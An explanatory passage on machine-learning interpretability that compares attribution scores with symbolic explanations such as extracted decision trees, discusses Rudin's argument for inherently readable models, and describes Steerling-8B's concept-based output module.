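Attribution scores show which inputs mattered for one output, while a symbolic explanation describes the procedure that produces that output. Much of the disagreement between supporters of the two approaches comes from treating them as answers to the same question.

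Attribution is most useful for searching a large number of decisions for possible faults. An auditor could compute gradients for a million loan decisions, pick out the thousand where the applicant's postcode had the highest scores, then change the postcode in those cases and run the model again. The scores only determine which cases the auditor tests, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues matters less here than it does for someone who takes the scores as the final answer. Attribution also works on images, text and tables without anyone first having to define a vocabulary of rules.

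But an auditor who searches for high attribution scores can miss cases where the inputs matter. Integrated Gradients gives both inputs of the exclusive-or network a score of zero at (1, 1), even though changing either one reverses the answer.

Symbolic explanations are most useful when people need to work out something they have not already observed. For the exclusive-or network, with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives x1 a score of 1 at (1, 0) and x2 a score of 1 at (0, 1). Someone who adds these scores to predict the output at (1, 1) gets 2, which means "yes". The network actually outputs 0, which means "no", and the rule "yes if exactly one input is 1" gives the same answer.

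People can also use a symbolic explanation to discover errors in a network or differences between networks. Researchers did this with the bracket circuit, the extracted parity automaton and the subtraction of one exact tree from another. Attribution scores for individual decisions don't allow this, because they don't define an output for other inputs.

The advantage depends on the symbolic explanation being right about the cases that matter. A fitted tree gives a definite prediction for every new input, and it may look just as convincing where it is wrong. An attribution score implies less about the network, so a reader has fewer chances to catch a mistake. Attribution graphs and SLIME's local formulas are compromises between the two approaches.

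### Readable models in place of explained ones

Some researchers oppose using either kind of explanation for high-stakes decisions that a readable model could make. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019. Rudin argues that an extracted explanation is wrong about the network on some inputs, and that people affected by a decision cannot tell whether their case is one of them. If the explanation were never wrong, it could replace the network. Rudin also disputes that readable models are generally less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. For example, a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend.

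Craven and Shavlik's heart disease results support this argument. A hospital that used the extracted tree instead of the network for predictions would lose 2.7 percentage points of accuracy, but the path through the tree would be the actual reason for each prediction. A tree learned directly from the data did much worse, so training a network first can produce a better readable model. Zhou and colleagues add that chance variation in a tree's structure matters less when the tree replaces the network. The tree describes its own predictions correctly even if another random sample would have produced a different tree.

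The usual reply is that many important inputs don't consist of meaningful features. On handwritten digits, even Frosst and Hinton's soft tree made about four times as many errors as the network it imitated. If replacing a medical image classifier with a tree increased errors by a similar factor, the harm to patients from wrong diagnoses could outweigh the benefit of a better explanation. An outside auditor also can't replace a model that a company already uses.

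Readable models also don't guarantee understanding. Participants in the study by Rawshan and colleagues made many mistakes with a tree of depth two or three in front of them. But this objection applies at least as much to trees extracted from networks, so it is no reason to prefer a network explained by a tree over a readable model.

Some developers avoid the choice by training large networks with readable parts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. A module near the model's output represents text using named concepts from a library of over 33,000. It scores each possible token by adding up the contributions of these concepts and of an unnamed remainder. On average benchmark performance, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.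 In smaller-scale experiments, the performance lost by adding the concepts did not grow with the amount of computation.

This weakens the claim that readable parts must make a language model much worse. But the module comes after the transformer layers, which detect the concepts by the same kind of opaque computation as in any other language model. A user can see that a concept raised a word's score, and can suppress that concept to change the output, but cannot follow how the model detected it. Steerling-8B therefore makes attribution more reliable and uses units that people can name, but users cannot check its computation from input to output as they can with a small tree.

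Rudin's argument is strongest for decisions about loans, bail or treatment that use a table of named features. A developer who wants to use a neural network for such decisions should first show that it beats the best readable model, including any tree extracted from the network itself, by enough to matter. For images and free text, the network is often so much more accurate that a readable model can't replace it, and the people responsible need to test the network directly as well as explain it.
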